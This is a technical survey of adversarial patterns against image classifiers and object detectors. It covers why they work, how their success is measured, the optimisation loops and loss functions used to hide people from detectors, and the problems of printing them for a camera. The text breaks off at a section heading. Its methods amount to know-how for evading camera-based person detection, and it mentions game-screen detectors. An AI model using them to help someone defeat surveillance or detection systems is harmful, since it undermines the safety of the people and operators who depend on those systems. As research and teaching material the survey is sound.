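# Adversarial visual patterns against image classifiers and object detectors, in the physical world and in games

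## What an adversarial pattern is and how its success is measured

An adversarial pattern is an image region or surface texture computed to cause a chosen error in a vision model, software that reports what a picture contains. A pattern printed on a T-shirt can keep a camera system from reporting the wearer, and one wrapped around a video game character can keep software that reads the player's screen from reporting the character. People see odd coloured shapes, or sometimes nothing unusual. These patterns are a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Work on adversarial images for deep neural networks dates from 2013, and by 2016 researchers had shown that some of these images still worked after being printed and photographed.

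### From pixels to labels and boxes

A vision model receives a digital image as a grid of numbers. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels is 10,000 numbers, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue.

A classifier gives one label to the whole image. It passes the image's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier then outputs the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the model's errors on a large set of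 labelled images.

An object detector locates objects as well as classifying them. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The network proposes many candidate boxes, each with coordinates, an objectness score (how strongly the network responds to the presence of any object in the box) and a score for each label. The confidence score is objectness times label score, so a box with objectness 0.8 and a "person" score of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.72. The software then discards every box whose confidence is below the confidence threshold. Where several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest confidence, a step called non-maximum suppression.

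Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold. A lower threshold finds more real objects but also raises more false alarms. It also makes attacks harder, because a pattern that hides the person in the 0.72 box must pull the confidence below 0.3 instead of, say, 0.5. Both thresholds are common. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compared eleven models, using a threshold of 0.5 for conventional detectors and 0.3 for detectors that accept a typed object name, because operators usually run the latter at 0.3.

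### Why small changes add up

To choose which pixels to change, an attacker needs to know how each one affects the score. The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score rises as the pixel's value rises, with every other pixel held fixed. If the gradient is 0.01, brightening the pixel by 0.03 raises the score by about 0.0003. If the gradient is negative, darkening the pixel raises the score. Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights, also computes the gradients for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network.

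At that rate no single pixel matters much, but there are a lot of pixels. Take the simplest possible classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and turns the resulting score into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. In a linear model the gradient for a pixel is simply its weight. Now raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by 0.03. All 10,000 changes push the score the same way, and it moves by

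10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.

An image that starts with a score of −1 ends with a score of +2, which raises its probability from 0.27 to 0.88. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a change of 0.03 is about 8 levels, which is hard to see.

If a coin toss decides instead whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.03, the effects mostly cancel. The typical shift in the score is 0.01 × 0.03 × √10,000 = 0.03, a hundredth of the shift in the worst direction, and it changes the probability by less than one percentage point.

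In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. With n inputs, an average weight size m and a limit epsilon on the change to each input, the score can move by up to epsilon × m × n. If epsilon and m stay the same, larger images therefore allow larger changes in the score. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most harmed the classifier raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read the digits.

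### From digital images to printed paper

The discovery came a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would give it a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. One well-known classifier labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", though they looked unaltered to a person.

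Two of their measurements have shaped later research. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes caused every image to be misclassified, while random noise about sixteen times as strong, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% correctly classified. They also tested adversarial images computed on one network against other networks, and some of the errors carried over, even to networks with a different design or different training data. The share that carried over ranged from 2% to 87% across the pairs of digit classifiers.

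Goodfellow and colleagues then replaced the slow search with a single quick step, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the training error with respect to every pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel by epsilon in that direction. This is exactly the worst-case change for a linear model. For a deep network it is only an approximation, but one good enough to cause misclassifications.

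All of this assumed that the attacker could give the model a file directly. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether altered images would still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They used an office printer, photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, and cropped out the pictures for the classifier. They did not account for printing when they computed the changes. With the fast method and a limit of 16 brightness levels, the classifier correctly labelled 36.3% of the altered digital files and 36.4% of their photographs. It correctly labelled 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered images, so printing and photography alone did not explain the errors.

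A more refined method worked better on digital images but worse on printed ones. It took many small steps towards the label to which the model gave the lowest probability. This cut accuracy on the digital files to 1.0%, but accuracy rose to 60.0% once the images had been printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the finer changes depend on exact pixel values that a camera does not preserve.

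Even the simple method's survival looks less general than it did in 2016. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the print test with six images, a different printer and a newer phone, and printing completely destroyed the unadapted changes. Changes computed to account for printing and photographing did survive.

### Two explanations and what each leaves open

The linear argument explains why random noise is weak, why a one-step method succeeds, and why very simple models have the same problem as deep ones. It also offers a reason why errors carry over between models. If different networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, a change in the same direction will cause errors in all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing a deep network with a simple linear one. When both got an adversarial image wrong,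 they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. A much less linear type of network agreed with the deep one in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not explain all the mistakes.

Deep networks are also less linear than the argument assumes. The common kind divides its input space into many regions, and the output is exactly linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction typically does. This contradicts the premise that the network behaves as one linear function around the image. The slope could still be roughly similar from region to region, which may be why the one-step method works anyway. But the linear argument does little to explain why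 the network is more sensitive in some directions than in others.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the training data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label. Some of these are features that people also use, such as ears or a tail. Others are faint patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. The paper's term for these is non-robust features, and according to the paper, an adversarial change works by overwriting them.

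In their main experiment, they took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new label for each image at random. They altered each image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it the new label, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting labels make no sense, because a dog might be labelled "truck" and a ship "cat". They then trained a fresh classifier only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained normally and 10% for guessing. The slight alterations must therefore have carried information about what trucks and cats look like. Separately trained models can pick up that information because it is in the data, which gives a second explanation of why errors carry over from one model to another.

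The experiment does not establish that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues point out that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, had built some that do not exploit such features. The account also does not explain why a network would store a useful regularity in such a fragile form.

More recent work addresses that last gap with superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features share directions and interfere with one another. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small artificial networks in which they could control the amount of superposition. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions, the attacks worked and followed the directions that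 the interference predicted. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause the vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think it might be the primary cause, while noting that no explanation is widely accepted. The accounts may be compatible, since *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks trained to resist adversarial changes drop their non-robust features, and so have fewer features to represent.

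### Goals, access and kinds of pattern

An attack on a classifier can target only the label. Attacks on a detector can have more goals, and four recur in the literature. A pattern may hide one object, so that the detector draws no box around it. It may change an object's label, for instance from "person" to "chair". It may make the detector report an object where there is none. Or it may suppress every detection in the image, including those of objects that the pattern does not touch.

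Each attack goal needs its own success rate. *DETOUR* (2026), which studies a related attack that tampers with the detector's training, defines separate rates for making a target object disappear, making objects disappear across the whole image, and generating false objects. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) counts a label change as successful only if the original object disappears from the detections and the target label appears. It also checks the size of the resulting boxes, because an anomaly detector could easily catch an absurdly small one.

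The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to neither and typically computes the pattern on a surrogate model, relying on transfer. Transfer is the success of a pattern against a model it was not computed on. White-box results are best read as worst-case estimates. Kurakin and colleagues measured white-box attacks and added a short black-box demonstration, in which a few printed images changed the label shown by a phone app that used a different model.

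Adversarial patterns come in two kinds. A bounded perturbation spreads over an image or texture and changes each pixel by no more than a small limit, epsilon. A patch stays within one area, where pixels may take any value. Kurakin and colleagues draw this contrast between their own prints and another group's work in 2016, which changed only the pixels on a pair of spectacle frames, but by any amount.

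In the linear example, a change of 0.03 to all 10,000 pixels moved the score by 3. Moving just 300 pixels, or 3% of the image, across the full range from 0 to 1 has the same effect (300 × 0.01 × 1 = 3). A patch is visible, but its changes are large enough for a camera to register. It can also be placed near its target instead of on it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches on car roofs and strips laid on the ground around the car.

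### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the chosen error occurs. This is easy to count for a classifier, but a detector requires a criterion for when a box counts as having found an object. The usual criterion is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. By convention, a detection is correct if it has the right label and its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5.

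A correct box is a true positive, a box that matches no object is a false positive, and an object without a matching box is a false negative. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low whenever either is low. All three depend on the confidence threshold.

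Average precision removes that dependence. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the confidence threshold is lowered. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages this over the labels, and often over several overlap thresholds. For example, *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports average precision for "person" across overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

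Structural similarity measures how visible a change is. It compares two images window by window on brightness, contrast and the arrangement of light and dark, then averages the results. Identical images score 1. The measure suits bounded perturbations but can mislead for patches, because a garish patch over 3% of an image leaves the other 97% identical and the average close to 1.

The overlap criterion causes trouble of its own. Suppose that a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and that a patch on the chest makes the detector draw a box around only the top 80 rows. The overlap is 8,000 / 20,000 = 0.4, so the person counts as missed. Cao and colleagues object that a self-driving car would brake for that box all the same. They propose a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeds only if no box touches the person at all. In one of their tests, an existing patch computed on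 the detector YOLOv2 had an ordinary success rate of 52.3% against the related YOLOv3, and 36.2% under the strict rule. (The strict rate counts images in which at least one person vanishes, where the ordinary one counts people, so the two are not perfectly comparable.)

Liang and colleagues show how much the success criterion alone can change a result. One model they tested, Qwen3-VL-2B, is a vision-language model, which takes an image with a typed request and writes its answer as text, in this case box coordinates. A patch pasted digitally onto people made it fail in 20.1% of cases when a correct box needed an overlap of 0.5, and in 95.6% when it needed an overlap of 0.9. In all of those failures the model still returned a box, but in a wrong or imprecise place. Against the conventional detector YOLO11s, the success rate was 78.3% at a required overlap of 0.5, and in nearly all of those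 cases the detector put no box on the person. A single success rate covers both kinds of failure, although a system that uses the output could notice a missing box much more easily than a misplaced one.

### One set of frames, several success rates

The choice of threshold and of counting unit can matter just as much. The following numbers are invented. A player wearing an adversarial pattern comes into view three times, for four video frames each time, and a detector gives these confidence scores to its box on the player:

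| Encounter | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Assume that every box fits the player well and that there are no false boxes. The results are then:

| What the tester counts | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the player is hidden | 10 of 12 (83%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
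| Encounters with at least one hidden frame | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Encounters hidden from start to finish | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Detector's F1 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

A tester could honestly report any success rate from 0% to 100% for this pattern. Average precision, however, would be 1.0, as if the pattern had done nothing, because every box is correct and precision stays at 1 however low the threshold goes. Cao and colleagues criticise average precision for overstating attacks, but here it understates one because it depends on the order of the scores and not on their level. The effect is seldom this extreme in real footage, which has false boxes mixed in among the true ones.

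Which row matters depends on what the detector's output triggers. If an alarm rings at the first detection, the pattern helps the attacker only when it prevents detection for the whole encounter. A visual aimbot, cheating software that aims at whatever its detector finds on the screen, may work much less well if it misses scattered frames, even if it eventually finds the player.

### The random-pattern control

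Any object stuck onto a person or a car covers part of it, and a detector may lose the target for that reason alone. Repeating the test with a random pattern of the same size in the same place shows whether this is happening. Suppose that in the invented frames, at a threshold of 0.5, a random pattern hides the player in 4 frames, all of them among the 10 that the adversarial pattern hid. That leaves 8 frames in which the detector still finds the player despite the random pattern. Only these frames test the effect of the adversarial pattern itself, and it succeeded in 6 of them, or 75%. Liang and colleagues call this measure the conditional attack success rate. They use a plain grey square as the control and count only images in which the model still finds the person behind it.

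The correction for the effect of a random patch can be large. In Woo and Lee's digital tests on aerial images, the detector's mAP was 56.2% without a patch, 20.0% with a random patch on the car roof, and 6.0% with an optimised patch there. By this measure, a random patch accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. The objectness score supports them more, since it fell by an average of 29% with the random roof patch and 73% with the optimised one.

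A control has to account for the clutter a patch adds as well as the area it covers. The strips that Woo and Lee placed around the car still cut mAP to 27.3% when their content was random, so clutter near an object can evidently disturb a detector too. This is a reason to prefer a random pattern to a plain grey square, which hides the same area but adds few of the edges and colour contrasts of an adversarial patch.

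*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) tested small printed patches on everyday objects and counted a result only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 higher with a random-noise patch than with the adversarial one. Larger patches worked better. Confidence in "person" fell from 0.68 with a patch 4 centimetres square to zero with one 11 centimetres square. But larger patches also hide more of the object, and at 16 centimetres square there was no valid result for the plant or the bottle.

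## How a pattern is computed

Computing an adversarial pattern is like training a vision model, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the pattern's pixels change until the model makes the error the attacker wants. The attacker expresses that goal as a loss, a single number that falls as the model's output gets closer to that error.

### The loop

For a patch that hides people from a detector, the loop runs like this:

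1. Fill the patch with random values, or start from an existing image.
2. Paste the patch onto the people in a batch of photographs, varying its size, angle and brightness at random.
3. Run the frozen detector on these pictures.
4. Compute the loss from the detector's scores.
5. Use backpropagation to find how each pixel of the patch affects the loss.
6. Move every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip any value below 0 or above 1 back into range.
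7. Return to step 2 with the next batch.

Much later work builds on the version in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019). They used the target detector to find the people in step 2, so nobody had to label the photographs. They point out that an attacker could therefore use footage from the place where the patch will appear.

The same patch goes onto every person, so the gradient in step 5 is an average over many photographs. A change that helps on one photograph and hurts on another largely cancels out, and what remains tends to work across different people and backgrounds. Computing a patch takes many rounds. The patches in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, which measure 256 by 256 pixels, took 150 passes through the training photographs.

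Every operation between the patch and the loss needs a usable gradient, including the pasting. In a 3D scene, this requires a differentiable renderer, software that can compute how each texture pixel affects the final image. A detector's last two operations, discarding low-confidence boxes and removing overlapping ones, are a problem because they are yes-or-no decisions, so attackers usually compute the loss from the candidate scores before either operation. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacked a detector that prunes its candidate regions halfway through. In each round, the attack ran the first half normally, then treated the surviving regions as constants.

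### Three update rules

The simplest rule is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which changes an image x with true label y in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here L is the model's training loss and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker adds the gradient term to raise the loss. To push the model towards a chosen wrong label instead, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the term.

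Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

If a pixel's value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest edge of the permitted range. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The one-step method is the special case with a single step and α = ε.

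A patch has no ε. Write A(p, x, t) for the picture that results from pasting patch p into photograph x under random viewing conditions t. The attacker looks for the p that minimises the average of L(A(p, x, t)) over many photographs and conditions, where L is now a loss that the attacker wants to lower. Averaging over t is called expectation over transformation, and it matters most for printed patterns. The update is

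p ← clip(p − α · g)

where g is the average gradient for the current batch and clip limits every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. In practice, many attackers use Adam, a standard training algorithm that adapts the step size for each pixel to its recent gradients. Chen and colleagues avoided clipping altogether. They wrote each pixel as tanh(v), a function whose output always lies between −1 and 1, and optimised v.

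None of these rules guarantees the best possible pattern. For bounded perturbations, Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starts around each of five small images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This suggests that the starting point matters little for small images and a small ε, but it does not show the same for patches. For *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) ran their patch attack from five random starts, with 300,000 iterations each, and kept the best result.

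### Two steps by hand

Take a pattern of three grey pixels with values 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose that a detector's raw score for "person" is

s = 2p₁ − p₂ + 0.5p₃ + 0.5

and that the logistic function turns this score into a confidence. The attacker wants a lower score, so the score itself can serve as the loss. Its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). A signed step of 0.2 therefore darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second.

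| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Step 1, before clipping | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | | |
| Step 1, after clipping | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Step 2, before clipping | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.2 | | |
| Step 2, after clipping | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.43 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the box disappears after the second step. A third step would take the first pixel to 0 and the confidence to 0.38, and further steps would change nothing. Without clipping, the confidence would fall to 0.37 after two steps, but the pixel values would be 1.1 and −0.3, which no screen or printer can produce.

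With a limit of ε = 0.25, the second step stops at 0.25, 0.95 and 0. This gives a score of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.51, so the detector still reports the person. The gradient never changes in this linear example, so a single step of 0.25 would have given the same values. In a deep network the gradient changes after every step, so the loop recomputes it.

### A target label for a classifier

The loss depends on the error that the attacker wants. For a classifier this is straightforward, because there is only one output to change. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would make a classifier answer "toaster" whatever else was in the picture. They maximised the average of

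log P(toaster | A(p, x, t))

over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. This is the same as minimising −log P, which is 4.6 when the model gives "toaster" a probability of 1% and 0.01 when it gives 99%. In their tests, the patch worked far better than a photograph of a real toaster pasted in the same way. A printed copy on a table next to a banana changed one classifier's answer from "banana" at 97% to "toaster" at 99%.

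Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way people set up image classification. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item. The patch is more salient than any real object. They expected that a detector would instead report a toaster where the patch is and detect everything else in the scene as usual.

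### Why a detector is harder to silence

A pattern has to change only one output to fool a classifier, but a detector produces many candidate boxes that cover the same object. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, divides the image into cells 32 pixels wide and makes five predictions per cell. A 640 by 640 pixel image therefore produces 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 candidates.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains why this makes hiding difficult. If a patch lowers only the most confident box on an object below the threshold, non-maximum suppression keeps the next most confident one, and the detector still reports the object. The patch has to bring every candidate box on the object below the threshold at once, including boxes of different sizes and shapes.

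### Hiding people

Thys and colleagues minimised the sum of three terms:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. If the highest score is below the threshold, so are all the others. L_tv is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches over noisy ones. L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce well. The weights α and β balance the terms, and Thys and colleagues set them by trial.

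Besides objectness, they tried the score for the label "person" and the product of that score and objectness. To compare them, they set the threshold at 0.4 and treated the detector's own boxes on the unaltered pictures as ground truth, so recall without a patch was 100% by definition.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowest "person" score | 77.6% |
| Lowest product of the two | 39.3% |
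| Lowest objectness | 26.5% |

Patches computed to lower the detector's score for the label "person" barely beat the random-noise control. Thys and colleagues noticed that these patches tended to make the detector label the person as another object instead of removing the box. One patch, computed to lower the product of the label score and the objectness score (how likely a box is to contain any object), looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

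Some newer detectors have no objectness score. For YOLOv10, *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* uses the "person" scores from both of the detector's output branches, before the sigmoid (logistic function) converts them to confidences. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) similarly uses the highest raw class scores. Raw scores probably help because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high confidence. At a confidence of 0.99 its slope is about 0.01, which leaves very little gradient to follow.

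According to *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), using only the highest score slows the optimisation and leads to weaker patches, because the top box keeps changing from one round to the next. Wu and colleagues avoid this by summing over all the candidates. They use raw scores, where a positive number means that an object is present, and each candidate with score s adds max(s + 1, 0)² to the loss. A score of 0.5 adds 2.25, a score of −0.5 adds 0.25, and anything below −1 adds nothing, so the optimisation ignores boxes that the detector will discard anyway. Their patch for YOLOv2 cut average precision for "person" from 63.6% to 10.7%, compared with 52.0% for a random patch and 48.0% for a grey one.

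The 2019 loss remains in use. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still starts from noise, minimises the highest objectness and penalises total variation. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the Thys method on two much newer detectors, again taking the clean detections as 100%. It lowered mAP to 16.2% on YOLOv8 and 15.8% on YOLOv9, while their own method lowered it to 7.4% and 7.0%. Their method averages the confidence of all "person" boxes above a threshold and adds two terms, one for the boxes' overlap with the true boxes and one for their overlap with each other.

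### Suppressing distant objects

Lee and Kolter showed that a patch does not have to touch the objects it hides. Their loss is the one that trained the detector in the first place, which compares all its predictions with all the true boxes and labels in the picture. They pushed it up instead of down:

p ← clip(p + α · sign(∇J(A(p, x, t), y)))

Here J is the detector's training loss and y is the set of true boxes and labels in photograph x. Each part of the image that contains an object contributes to J, which rises most when the detector misses every object. The patch can therefore raise J by disturbing predictions far from its own position. This goes against what Brown and colleagues expected of detectors, although they were considering a patch optimised for one label.

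They tested the patch at random positions in photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, against the detector YOLOv3:

| Confidence threshold | mAP without patch | mAP with patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 7.2% |

At any one threshold, the patch removed between 75% and 82% of the detector's mAP, a large effect for something that need not overlap any of the objects. Lee and Kolter summarise this as a fall from 55.4% to single digits, but that compares the first row's starting value with the last row's result. In their webcam test, the effect weakened with distance, and the patch had to be larger to suppress objects far from it.

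### Patterns that look natural

An unrestricted patch usually looks like a garish abstract print. That may not matter if only software processes the images, but people notice it. Attackers can make a patch look more ordinary in two main ways, both of which weaken it.

The first is to search among pictures that a generative network can produce. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) used a generator that turns a list of 120 numbers, z, into a picture of a dog. They kept the usual loop but passed the gradient back through the generator and updated z instead of the pixels. After each step, they clipped every number in z to the range from −τ to τ. Values close to zero give the most realistic pictures, so a small τ keeps the dog realistic, while a larger τ allows patches that are more effective but less realistic.

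A picture of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours has 49,152 values. A search that varies only 120 numbers cannot reach most possible patches, including many of the strongest. Hu and colleagues give another reason why the generated patches are weaker, which is that training on so many natural images has already made detectors robust to most naturally occurring distortions. In a survey of 24 people, 67% judged one generated patch natural and 75% judged another natural, compared with 8% for a patch by Thys and colleagues. In a second survey, everyone judged a real photograph natural.

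The other way is to keep optimising the pixels directly and add a penalty for differing from a chosen picture. Brown and colleagues did this in 2017 to disguise their toaster patch as a tie-dye pattern. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, applied the idea to person detectors, minimising

L = L_det + 4 · L_sim + 0.5 · L_tv

L_det is the average over the boxes of the objectness score times the "person" score. L_sim is minus the square of the cosine similarity between the patch p and the chosen picture n. The cosine similarity is Σpn / (√Σp² · √Σn²), with each sum taken over all pixels. It equals 1 when the patch and picture match, so the lowest possible L_sim is −1.

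The following figures show how much less effective a patch becomes when it is made to look natural. They give mAP on a standard set of pedestrian photographs, where 100% means the patch has no effect and lower numbers mean a stronger patch.

| Detector | Natural-looking patch | Unrestricted patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.1% (Hu and colleagues) | 2.1% (Thys and colleagues) |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.7% (Hu and colleagues) | 3.3% (Thys and colleagues) |
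| YOLOv3-tiny | 6.5% (Guesmi and colleagues) | 2.5% (same method, no similarity penalty) |

The last row is the cleanest comparison because only the penalty differs, while in the other two rows the methods also use different losses. All these patches lowered mAP much more than random ones, which left it at about 75% to 79% on the same three detectors. The choice of picture can matter more than the penalty. Against YOLOv3-tiny, Guesmi and colleagues got an mAP of 6.5% with a picture of a dog, 18.4% with a bicycle and 42.7% with a cat.

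Better image generators have since replaced the one that Hu and colleagues used. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many current image generators, with the same kind of loss. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several more such attacks on common detectors.

### How the optimisation goes wrong

A pattern can fit its training conditions too closely. Thys and colleagues always pasted their patch at the centre of the person during training, and in the pictures where it failed, it was off-centre. Training with random placement does not always solve this problem. When Hu and colleagues randomly shifted a generated patch, the detector's mAP rose from 8.7% to 30.2%, and a patch trained with random shifts did no better, at 31.6%. With all their transformations applied at once, from rotation to blur, mAP was above 60% whether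 or not the patch was trained with them. Hu and colleagues suspect that the generator's range of pictures is too narrow to contain a patch that works under all the transformations. Guesmi and colleagues' results support this. When they added creases, rotation and noise, mAP rose from 10.0% to 69.2% for the generated patch, but only from 6.5% to 15.4% for their own patch, which can use any pixel values.

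The training photographs can also have too little variety in how large people appear. Cao and colleagues report that patches computed on pictures about 600 pixels wide do poorly on driving footage at least 1,200 pixels wide, where pedestrians take up a smaller part of the frame. They added wide borders to half of the training pictures to make people smaller relative to the frame, and the resulting patches worked better on such footage.

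A more deceptive failure is a low loss when the detector still reports the person. Suppose that 20 candidate boxes cover a person, and the patch lowers the confidence of 19 to 0.01 but leaves one at 0.70. The average is only 0.04, but the detector still reports the person at any usual threshold. Penalty terms can mislead in a similar way. Guesmi and colleagues found that the similarity term improved much faster than the detection term, and then the total loss stopped improving, so they squared the similarity term to slow it down.

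Sometimes the loss does not match the attacker's goal. *DPatch* (2018) was an earlier attempt to disable a whole detector with one patch. According to Lee and Kolter, it trains towards a false target in which the patch is the only object. They suspect that once the detector finds the patch, the loss is already low, and the remaining detections add little to it. The original version also did not clip pixel values, so its patches contained impossible colours. When Lee and Kolter added clipping and tested the method at random positions, mAP at the lowest threshold was still 39.6%, compared with 13.8% for their own patch and 55.4% with no patch.

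Even a loss that tracks mAP closely can fail to hide a person from the detector. Cao and colleagues argue that if the attack lowers only the scores, the best-fitting boxes disappear first and looser ones with moderate confidence replace them, so mAP falls but the detector still detects a person. Using overlap alone as the loss did not work either, because the confidence stayed high. They therefore multiplied objectness, "person" score and overlap with the true box, and minimised the largest product.

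This usually helped, but results on YOLOv3-tiny were mixed. With full access to the model, their patch cut mAP to 3.2%, compared with 10.8% for the earlier method they built on. It did worse by their own strict measure, under which no box may touch the person, succeeding in 75.3% of images compared with 80.1% for the earlier method. The term Yan and colleagues use to separate overlapping boxes carries a similar risk. They intend it to make the boxes suppress each other, but boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive non-maximum suppression. The extra boxes would count as false positives and lower mAP without hiding anyone.

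## Making a printed pattern work in front of a camera

On a computer, the attacker controls every pixel of the pattern that the model receives. When the pattern is printed and filmed, the ink, light, distance, cloth and camera all alter those pixels. Attackers therefore simulate these changes while they compute the pattern. How well the printed pattern works depends largely on how closely the simulation matches real filming.

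### What printing and filming change

A printer cannot produce every colour that a screen can, and the colours it does produce come out shifted. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used commercial colour 3D printing for the objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The colours were clearly wrong, and the error varied from one print to the next. Paper prints can be more accurate. The stickers in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) came from an industrial printer costing about $35,000, of the kind print shops use.

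A printed pattern loses detail as it gets farther from the camera. Suppose a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, and a detector shrinks each frame to 416 pixels across. A board 40 centimetres wide measures 72 pixels across at 2 metres, 36 at 4 metres and 18 at 8 metres. If the attacker computed the board's pattern at 300 by 300 pixels, each pixel the detector receives at 8 metres averages nearly 280 of the original pixels.

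Turning the board 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width. On clothing, part of the pattern wraps around the body out of view, and folds hide or displace the rest. Lighting changes brightness and tint, while movement and poor focus add blur. Most cameras also compress video, which discards more of the fine detail, but none of the six experiments described below lists compression among its simulated conditions.

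### Averaging over viewing conditions

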